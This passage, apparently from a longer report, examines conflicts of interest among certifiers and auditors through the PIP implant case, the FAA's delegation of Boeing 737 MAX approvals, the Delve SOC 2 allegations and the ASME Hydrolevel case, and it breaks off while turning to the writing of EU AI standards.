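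No court has found that TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance in order to please PIP. Habit, cost or an honest reading of the directive would have led it to do the same. Changing who paid the auditor would not have been enough, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee from a central fund would still have found a tidy factory if PIP knew when to expect a visit. The conflict of interest explains at most part of the failure. Weak legal duties and a well-organised fraud explain more, and the fraud depended heavily on advance notice. The Aix court concluded that surprise visits would necessarily have exposed it.

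### What the 2017 regulation changed

In September 2013, before the courts had finished, the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies make unannounced audits. Their association, Team-NB (2015), issued guidance on testing products during these audits. In April 2017, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the 1993 directive and has applied since May 2021. The PIP case heavily influenced the new rules, according to Mezher's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017).

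The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires notified bodies to audit factories without notice at least once every five years, in addition to ordinary annual audits, and to check samples of devices against the technical file. For the riskiest devices, the annual checks must also cover essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantity of material the manufacturer made or bought with the number of finished devices. That comparison would have exposed PIP in 2004, and a notified body can no longer avoid it by not examining the purchasing records.

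Requiring every certifier to make surprise visits also removes the commercial disadvantage of making them, because a manufacturer gains little by switching to another certifier.

The regulation also tightened supervision of the notified bodies. Previously, a member state could designate a body largely on its own judgement, so a lenient authority in one country could let weak certificates into all the others. Now a joint team, with experts from the Commission and other member states, assesses each applicant alongside the national authority. Existing bodies had to apply again. All notified bodies must employ enough qualified staff of their own and take full responsibility for work done by subsidiaries, like the French one that TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

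Notified bodies may not sell manufacturers advice on designing, making or marketing the devices they assess. Manufacturers still choose and pay the body that assesses their devices, but they may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that a body refused. These rules make it harder to shop secretly for a lenient certifier.

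### Fewer certifiers and a long queue

Around 80 notified bodies assessed medical devices in the early 2010s. Joint assessments drove some out before the regulation. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only 20 bodies, including TÜV Rheinland, had qualified under them. The number of qualified bodies passed 50 in 2025.

Manufacturers needed new certificates for products that had been on sale for years. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear from the market, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Many products therefore stayed on sale under their old certificates, though with some of the new monitoring.

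A shortage of assessors helps their independence in one way, because a manufacturer that has waited a year for a certificate can hardly threaten to switch to another assessor. But the shortage also makes it harder for a regulator to suspend a poor assessor, because its clients would have nowhere else to go.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed to lighten the regulation. Its draft would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and allow longer gaps between routine audits where a manufacturer's record justified them. Notified bodies would make unannounced audits only when they had a specific reason. The changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

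The proposal could shorten the queue and save careful manufacturers money. For surprise visits, though, it would bring back something close to the rule in Schmitt, under which the assessor has to notice a warning sign first. By TÜV Rheinland's account, PIP's implants did not show an unusual rupture rate until late 2009, so before then a surprise visit would have depended on an auditor noticing the missing gel.

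## Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft

TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP, but many of the people who approve Boeing's airliner designs are Boeing employees. They act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, while Boeing pays their salaries. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led Congress to change the rules for these employees.

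### How the FAA delegates its work

An American airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of its design. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of its role. Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's 2024 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

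For decades, the FAA appointed individual engineers to make findings on its behalf. Many of them worked for manufacturers, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005, the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole company, which then forms a unit of employees, called delegates here, to make the findings. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

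Boeing submits plans showing how it will prove that each system complies. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to hand to Boeing's unit. Boeing's designers run the tests and write the analyses, and a delegate in that unit checks them and approves them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA reviews some of this work, chosen according to risk, and issues the type certificate. The agency meant to delegate routine matters and keep anything new or critical to safety.

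Delegates must act independently of the company when they do FAA work. But while Boeing was developing the MAX, it supervised and paid its delegates, and it appointed them with little FAA involvement. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) explains that Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the delegates and the FAA's engineers. This spared the engineers many routine questions but made it harder for a worried delegate to reach them.

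Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 delegates, and those engineers also had their own certification work.

### MCAS on its way to approval

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. Two sensors measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

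In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee identified four delegates who knew about this test and found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to.

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The group decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A delegate agreed to the plan. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that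 its employees had repeatedly described it to regulators by name and as a new function. The committee accepted that some documents described it that way.

Originally, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing gave the software a less critical safety rating, so it did not have to undergo more complex assessments. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could repeatedly move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

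A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot did.

The FAA initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses related to MCAS. In December 2016, it delegated approval of one to Boeing's unit. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the final version to the unit. By then, the unit was responsible for 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, compared with 28 of 87 in 2013. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

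A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on both flights that crashed. It activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the pilots could not recover from the dives.

### What the FAA missed

In a timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020), the US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about MCAS's wider operating range, but that Boeing had not pointed out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers. Boeing says it told regulators about the low-speed version many times.

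An international group of aviation regulators concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate parts of the FAA in fragments. FAA engineers discuss unusual features of a design in documents called issue papers. The MAX had 88, and none was specifically about MCAS. The group thought an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

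In December 2015, a Boeing delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, a delegate asked whether airline pilots could cope. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that the software did not violate any requirement. The FAA never heard about the delegate's concern, which in DeAngelo's terms was a failure of reporting rather than discovery.

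Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision, but the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

FAA staff also felt pressure from industry. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff invited responded, so the results may not represent the rest. But the committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

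Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which places heavy blame on both Boeing and the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained, finding in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give delegates enough independence.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Since January 2022, the law has required manufacturers to get the FAA's approval for each new delegate who works on aircraft design. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may stop delegates from talking directly to FAA staff. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a delegate's FAA work can face a civil penalty.

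The Act also requires the FAA to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a decision on a critical design feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move flight controls without a pilot's command. If these rules had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to explain MCAS, and the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

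But the Act did not change who employs the delegates. Boeing still selects the candidates and pays them.

The Act also required the expert panel's review, which began in 2023. By then, Boeing had separated the management of its delegates from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to advise the delegates. The panel found that these changes reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, because Boeing could still penalize delegates through decisions about salary and furloughs. Some delegates officially had new supervisors but continued to report to the old ones. Supervisors who influenced delegates' pay also helped audit how well the delegates did their FAA work.

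Interviewees told the panel that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the delegates and the agency's oversight team without consulting them. The panel interviewed more than 250 people but did not measure how common these problems were. Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing could not give the panel figures showing whether its reforms had worked. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

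### The door plug and Boeing's authority since

The panel was still finishing its review when a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal. In June 2025, the safety board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and said ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

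This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether delegates should approve designs, but it does show the limits of taking work back from the manufacturer. Besides the type certificate, each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these for the MAX in 2019. FAA staff had therefore certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft themselves, and without a record of the repair they had no reason to check the bolts.

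In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a MAX that the delegate had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The delegate apparently judged correctly, but the pressure had continued despite the new law.

The FAA nevertheless began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again that month for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Boeing had lost this authority for the 787 in 2022. Boeing also kept its broader authorisation under ODA, which the FAA had renewed for three years from June 2025 but can withdraw sooner.

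### Could anyone else do the job?

The best argument for delegation is that the people who design an airliner know the most about it, which is why aviation regulators around the world use manufacturers' employees. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to figures cited by the House committee. If the FAA took all of these back, it would have about 17 times as many approvals to make. Its workload might grow by less than that, since it is already supposed to keep the hardest cases, but it would still need many more engineers. It would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the manufacturers, which can usually pay more.

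Supporters can also point to the safety record. Over the two decades before the Lion Air crash, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. These figures make it hard to argue that delegation generally leads to dangerous aircraft. They are weaker evidence that delegation made flying safer, because training, equipment and air traffic control also improved. They also exclude both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

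Paying the delegates from public funds would weaken the self-interest threat, but it might not have exposed the problem with MCAS. The FAA's own engineers, whom Boeing did not pay, were responsible for the two safety analyses for most of the project. According to the inspector general, the agency did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A draft FAA review after that crash found that Boeing's safety assessment could not have shown an independent reviewer how the whole system worked and interacted with other systems.

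Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing* that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Even a financially independent assessor can depend on the manufacturer to learn which changes need scrutiny, much as AI assessors depend on developers for access. With MCAS, financial and informational dependence reinforced each other, because Boeing had a commercial reason to present the software as a small change and the FAA did not know enough to disagree.

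Independent testing can reduce this dependence, but only if the manufacturer does not influence the tests. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

Regulators also need people who can understand what a manufacturer discloses. The expert panel heard that experienced staff were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA teams that oversee it. At Boeing, the remaining experts had to spend more time on delegated work, which left less time to train their successors. If this continues, Boeing may lose the expertise that justified delegation.

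## Security audits sold together with compliance software

Boeing pays the delegates who judge its aircraft. In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor works for a separate firm, but that firm may get most of its clients from a company that sells software for passing the examination. In March 2026, anonymous former customers of one such software company, Delve, alleged that it had been writing the auditors' conclusions. Delve denies this.

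### What a SOC 2 report contains

A company that holds other firms' data, such as a payroll service, has to persuade each of them that the data is safe. It is cheaper to have an accountant examine its systems once and show every customer the report than to let each customer inspect them. This is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The accountant looks at controls, such as a rule that staff lose system access the day they leave.

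The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

In the report, the company describes its system, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion. A long final part lists each control, the auditor's test of it and the result, including any "exceptions" (cases where the control failed).

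Only a licensed accounting firm that is independent of the company may sign a SOC 2 opinion. The oversight board that Congress created after Enron inspects audits of listed companies, not SOC 2 work. Firms that do SOC 2 work undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm checks a sample of their work every three years, and state boards can withdraw their licences. Companies usually share their SOC 2 reports in confidence, so a customer can seldom compare one with others from the same auditor.

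### From software to auditor

Companies used to spend months preparing for SOC 2 audits, gathering evidence in spreadsheets and screenshots. Vanta, founded in 2018, and similar providers automated much of this work. Their software connects to a company's cloud accounts, checks settings such as whether staff need a second login factor, and stores the results for the auditor. It also supplies template policies for the company to adapt.

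Start-ups that buy compliance software often have no auditor and don't know how to choose one, so the software vendor introduces them to one. Some vendors sell the audit as part of the package. Delve advertised that its price included the audit and that it would handle everything from finding the auditor to delivering an "exception-free" report.

| What passes | Client hires its own auditor | Tool provider bundles the audit |
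|---|---|---|
| Software fee | Client → tool provider | Client → tool provider |
| Audit fee | Client → auditor | Client → tool provider → auditor |
| New clients | Auditor finds its own | Tool provider → auditor |
| Evidence | Client → auditor | Client → provider's software → auditor |
| Report | Auditor → client → client's customers | Auditor → tool provider → client → client's customers |

The arrangement makes audits faster, because the auditor knows the software, and more thorough, because a program can check every employee's account where a person would check 20. But it also undermines DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with many clients can afford to offend one of them. Suppose an auditor has 300 clients, all from one tool provider, and makes $1,000 a year on each. Losing one client would hardly matter, but if the provider responds to a bad report by sending them all to a rival, the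 auditor loses $300,000 a year. A scandal could cost it no more than that, so the auditor is financially better off staying silent about a problem unless exposure is certain.

### What the former customers allege

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve. It joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. Someone at one of those customers investigated with people at others and published the results the following March under the name DeepDelver.

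DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) relies mainly on 575 leaked files, 494 of which were SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the reports, as did a nonsensical sentence about cloud infrastructure. A sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The widely repeated claim that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical comes from these matches, which show only that almost all the reports came from a common template. DeepDelver also compared whole reports side by side and found little difference beyond company names, short descriptions, diagrams and signatures.

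The more serious allegation is that some draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favourable opinion before the customers had described their systems or signed anything. In two test entries, someone had typed strings such as "sdf" in place of a company's details, and the same strings appeared in the generated reports. Another report carried one audit firm's name on its cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

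DeepDelver also looked at the 259 Type II reports. In all of them, the auditor had been unable to test the same four controls because, according to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident, changed the roles of key staff or lost a customer during the period. (The fourth control was about holding cyber insurance, but the result beside it was about incidents.) These reasons are hard to believe. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is only about 7%, and many start-ups lose customers more often than that.

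Other allegations are about the evidence itself. DeepDelver says that Delve's software let customers accept with a click ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks. It also says that Delve marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had undergone neither.

By DeepDelver's estimate, more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used two audit firms that Delve presented as American but that operated from India. When DeepDelver approached one of them directly, the firm was willing to arrange both a SOC 2 report and a certificate under ISO 27001, the international information-security standard, for less than $2,000. Delve had first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000 for SOC 2 alone, then lowered its price to $6,000 for both, including a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security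 specialists). Spending the whole $6,000 on the test would have paid the testers $30 an hour. DeepDelver says its employer got only an automated scan.

DeepDelver acknowledges that customers played a part in this. The company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective buyer false answers about its security. Many buyers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test or the risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send them. Like the factories in Gujarat, the customers chose their auditor and mostly wanted to pass cheaply.

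### What Delve replied

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, denies that the company issues reports. It says that Delve collects information and gives auditors access to it, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports and opinions. It also says that customers may bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network, whose firms also work with other compliance platforms.

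Delve argued that similar wording is normal because most platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It said the report templates came from the auditors. Delve denied that the board minutes and policies were fake evidence, saying they were templates that customers were responsible for reviewing and changing.

In early April, Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some auditors from its network and halting any automation involved in the auditors' work. But he described the affair as a cyberattack, in which someone bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He accused DeepDelver of mixing fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

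Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and said that customers would now be able to read its exchanges with auditors.

### How far the documents settle it

The reply about templates answers part of the case well. Two start-ups that rent the same cloud servers and follow the same standard will have similar controls, and an auditor may reasonably test them in the same way. After the December email, which also accused Delve of generating the reports itself, Delve assured customers that "no two audit reports are the same". This was an odd assurance to give if overlap is to be expected, but it does not prove fraud.

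An auditor cannot know test results before testing, yet in Delve's own description of its process, the draft report comes before the auditors' tests. DeepDelver compared drafts with final versions and found no changes beyond the auditor's signature. Delve could say that the drafts held the usual wording for a clean result, and that auditors would have changed it if a test had failed. Everyone could in principle have passed, but that would not explain why 259 companies had the same uneventful three months.

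Who wrote the template, Delve or the auditors, also matters less than it seems. If Delve wrote the conclusions, a vendor was judging controls it had helped set up. The reports were no better if the auditors wrote the conclusions and signed without testing the controls, though the fault was then mainly theirs.

A cyberattack would not disprove any of this, because stolen documents can be genuine, and Kaushik described the spreadsheet as Delve's own. In December he had told customers that human error had made it public, though someone could also have copied it deliberately. No outsider has published a review of the auditors' working papers, which would show whether the auditors did any tests.

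### Customers, investors and courts

Customers reacted within hours. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape told users on 20 March that its security controls existed independently of Delve, and that the question was whether Delve had verified them properly. According to bsykes's *The Delve Scandal*, the software company Lovable, which Delve had promoted as a customer, announced the same day that it had moved to Vanta in late 2025 and that another firm had audited it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* also names Wispr Flow and 11x among the companies leaving for rival platforms.

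LiteLLM, which makes software that connects developers to AI models, also dropped Delve and decided to redo its certifications, according to a news item on Simplify's *Delve Technologies* page. LiteLLM had recently experienced a malware incident, which a proper SOC 2 examination might not have prevented.

The consultancy Development Corporate wrote that further leaks of internal documents showed Delve telling investors about product features it had not yet built, and that this could amount to securities fraud. DeepDelver also accused Delve of passing off another start-up's open-source tool as its own. Kaushik replied that the tool's licence allowed commercial use and that Delve had substantially rebuilt the tool.

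Y Combinator asked Delve to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, as Hills reported for the news site Villpress, while Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways". Insight Partners, which led a $32 million investment in Delve in 2025, removed and then restored a blog post about the deal, according to Particle.news' *Y Combinator Drops Delve After Allegations Over Open-Source Code and Compliance Claims*.

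The legal consequences are less clear than some headlines imply. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes one filed in California on 1 April against Mercor, a supplier of training data to AI companies, over a data breach. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance products itself, blames Mercor's reliance on Delve. None of these accounts, most from spring 2026, records a finding against Delve or its auditors by a court, a regulator or a state accountancy board.

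### The accountants' guidance, term by term

The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, had already warned on 1 February 2026 that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of SOC work. In April it published fuller guidance, *SOC engagements*, on contracts between auditors and tool providers. The guidance does not name Delve, and it applies the AICPA's existing code of conduct without adding prohibitions.

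An auditor must always be independent of its client. It must also be independent of the tool provider if the provider is a "responsible party", which depends on what the provider does and what the examination covers. For example, a tool provider might also manage a client's laptops. If the report covers the provider's controls over those laptops, the provider has to vouch for the controls, and an auditor with a financial stake in the provider could not examine them. SOC 2 often allows a company to leave a supplier's controls out of scope, in which case this requirement would usually not apply. If the provider belongs to the auditor's network of firms, the auditor must also consider the provider's ties to the client.

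In other cases the auditor weighs the threats that the contract creates, much as under IESBA's code. Several common terms create such threats.

When an audit is bundled with compliance software, the auditor must still set its own fee. It may charge less because it knows the software and works faster, but its independence may be impaired if the software provider effectively controls the price or ties it to other services. Delve advertised audits as "included in price", which could be a breach depending on whether Delve or the auditor set the audit fee.

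An auditor that gets a large share of its clients from one provider, or works only with that provider, has a reason to keep it happy even if the auditor pays no commission. If the auditor does pay for introductions, it may have to tell the client in writing. The guidance doesn't limit the share of clients that may come from one source, whereas the EU has a 70% cap on an auditor's other fees. If DeepDelver's figure of 99% is right, Delve could have had great power over the two firms, depending on how much other work they had.

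A contract may require the auditor to finish within a fixed time, whatever it finds, even though auditors need to decide for themselves how much evidence to collect and how many people to assign. The software provider may also ask to observe the audit or sit in on the auditor's conversations with the client, which could make the client reluctant to complain about the software.

Non-disparagement clauses forbid the auditor to criticise the tool provider. Suppose the software shows that all employees have finished their security training, but the auditor discovers that ten have not. The auditor has to tell the client, which it can hardly do without criticising the software. A clause that prevents this disclosure conflicts with the auditor's professional standards.

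**Payment for access to evidence.** In this arrangement, the auditor pays the tool provider to see the client's records. An auditor on a small fixed fee would then have a reason to examine fewer of them. The provider could also cut off access during a dispute, which might leave the auditor without enough evidence to support an opinion.

The guidance also covers advertising, because an auditor is responsible for how others market its services. Advertising that guarantees a clean audit or calls an auditor "AICPA-approved" may break the code. Delve's promise of an "exception-free" report looks like such a guarantee. Even after the scandal broke, its offer of free repeat audits described the new auditors as "AICPA-accredited", which is close to "AICPA-approved".

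All these duties fall on the accountant, so a tool provider that employs no accountants can keep proposing the same contracts, and an auditor that refuses may lose the work to one that signs. The guidance gives an honest auditor good reasons to refuse but does little about an auditor willing to sign anything, which is the conduct DeepDelver alleges.

### What the card industry's rules would have caught

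Two other American security schemes rely on private assessors hired and paid by the companies they assess. Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre* explains that card companies including Visa and Mastercard set up the PCI Security Standards Council, whose data standard is meant to discourage businesses from keeping large stores of card numbers that thieves could take. Smaller merchants can generally assess themselves, while larger ones usually hire a firm that the council has qualified.

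The council allows these firms to sell security products to the merchants they assess, on certain conditions. A firm must disclose in its assessment report if the merchant uses security products that the firm made, configured or manages. If it recommends one of its own products to fix a problem, it must also mention alternatives on the market. It must separate duties so that its assessors have no conflict of interest, and it may not assess a company it owns or invests in.

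The payment card rules are looser than the ISO rules for certifiers. They would let a company openly sell a customer the software and also assess that customer, which Delve denies doing, if it kept the two teams apart. The disclosure rule would probably not have exposed Delve's links with its auditors, because the product belonged to Delve and the auditors were separate firms, so a reader of the report would not have learned who had introduced the customer to the auditor.

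The council's quality checks might have done more to catch the repeated mistakes. The council can call for samples of an assessor's reports and working papers, and it uses red on its public list to mark firms that fall short. A reviewer who compared 20 of the 494 leaked reports would have noticed the repetition. SOC 2's peer reviewers also read reports, but if they pick only one or two from a firm, they can mistake a template for careful work.

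### What the defence department's rules would have caught

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that handle sensitive government information. An authorised outside firm must assess many of them. Anyone who has helped a contractor prepare must wait three years before taking part in that contractor's assessment. Under the ISO rules for management systems, the usual wait is two years.

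If Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, it was both preparing its customers and judging them, which CMMC would forbid. But SOC 2 already required the auditors to reach their own conclusions, so the ban alone would not have added much. The ban also allows the arrangement Delve says it had, in which one company prepares the customer and introduces it to another for the assessment, so an assessor could still depend on a single consultant for nearly all its work.

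CMMC has stricter controls on who may become an assessor. Assessment firms must undergo a review of foreign ownership and influence and pass a government assessment of their own security. Individual assessors need certification and a background check. If Delve's auditors were really foreign firms using American mailing addresses, as DeepDelver alleges, they would have found it much harder to qualify under CMMC.

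The scheme also makes evidence harder to change after an assessment. For six years, the contractor must keep the files that the assessors relied on, along with a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The assessment firm records the hashes in a government database. Investigators could then establish which documents the assessors had used, and the contractor could not replace them without detection after a leak. Investigators could not tell from the hashes that board minutes described a meeting that never happened, so an assessor would have to ask a director about the meeting.

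## When vendors and insurers write the standard

Auditors, certifiers and inspectors work from requirements written by other people, often volunteers whose employers sell the products the requirements cover. In the 1970s, one such volunteer used an American boiler code against his employer's competitor, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that publishes engineering codes. The codes were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). A boiler that runs dry can explode, so the code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge.

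McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Its device used a float that dropped with the water, while Hydrolevel, a newer company, sold a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so the probe had a short time delay so it wouldn't cut off the fuel whenever the surface dipped. In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

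John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, and they decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the question in a way they thought would get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president sent it to ASME, whose staff passed it to Hardin. He could answer alone if he treated his answer as "unofficial", and he wrote a reply condemning time delays. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on the society's letterhead.

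The reply was poorly reasoned, because a delay does no harm if the installer sets the device high enough to cut off the fuel in time. But M&M's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

A former customer told Hydrolevel about the letter, and the company complained in March 1972. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint in May. ASME then told Hydrolevel that the code did not forbid time delays, but it "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal covered the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original question, and commended him for his "forthright manner". His role came out the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold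 everything except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

ASME argued that it should not be liable unless it had approved what its volunteers did or they had meant to benefit the society. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that James and Hardin had acted with "apparent authority", since ASME's name led customers to believe the letter. If liability depended on the society's approval, a society could protect itself by never finding out what its volunteers were doing. Blackmun also reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent abuse by its volunteers.

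The dissenters doubted that such societies could prevent abuse, and they worried that plaintiffs would sue non-profits instead of the companies that had gained from the abuse. The majority replied that ASME had already introduced new procedures because of this lawsuit.

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) presents the case as a lesson about committee members who neglect their responsibilities. That is fair, but James's employer valued his influence on standards. In November 1973, when M&M had more than 70% of the market, an M&M executive recommended keeping him on and credited the company's success largely to his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies".

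### Balance, consensus, comment and appeal

Standards bodies have four main safeguards against this kind of influence. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits American standards bodies, requires all of them.

To balance interests, no single group, such as manufacturers, should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Members must also consider and answer objections, and reach consensus, which means more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Outsiders can comment on a draft before the committee adopts it. The accountants' institute, the AICPA, is taking comments on its draft criteria for SOC 2 security examinations until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Finally, anyone harmed by a decision can appeal.

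Most of these safeguards would have done little for Hydrolevel, because they apply when a committee writes a standard, and Hardin was interpreting an existing one. An appeal could have helped, but James chaired the subcommittee that considered Hydrolevel's complaint. ISO's rule for product certifiers bars anyone who evaluated a product from deciding whether to certify it, and a similar rule would be sensible for appeals.

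Each safeguard also has a practical weakness. Balance depends on how the standards body sorts people into groups, and a consultant who counts as independent may have vendors as clients. Consensus favors companies that can send someone to every meeting. Public comment works only if people other than vendors have time to read a long technical draft.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as adequate risk management and human oversight, and leaves the details to standards. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is doing the work. European standards for implants or toys deal with physical safety, but the AI standards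 must also deal with discrimination and other fundamental rights, where it is harder to say which questions are technical.

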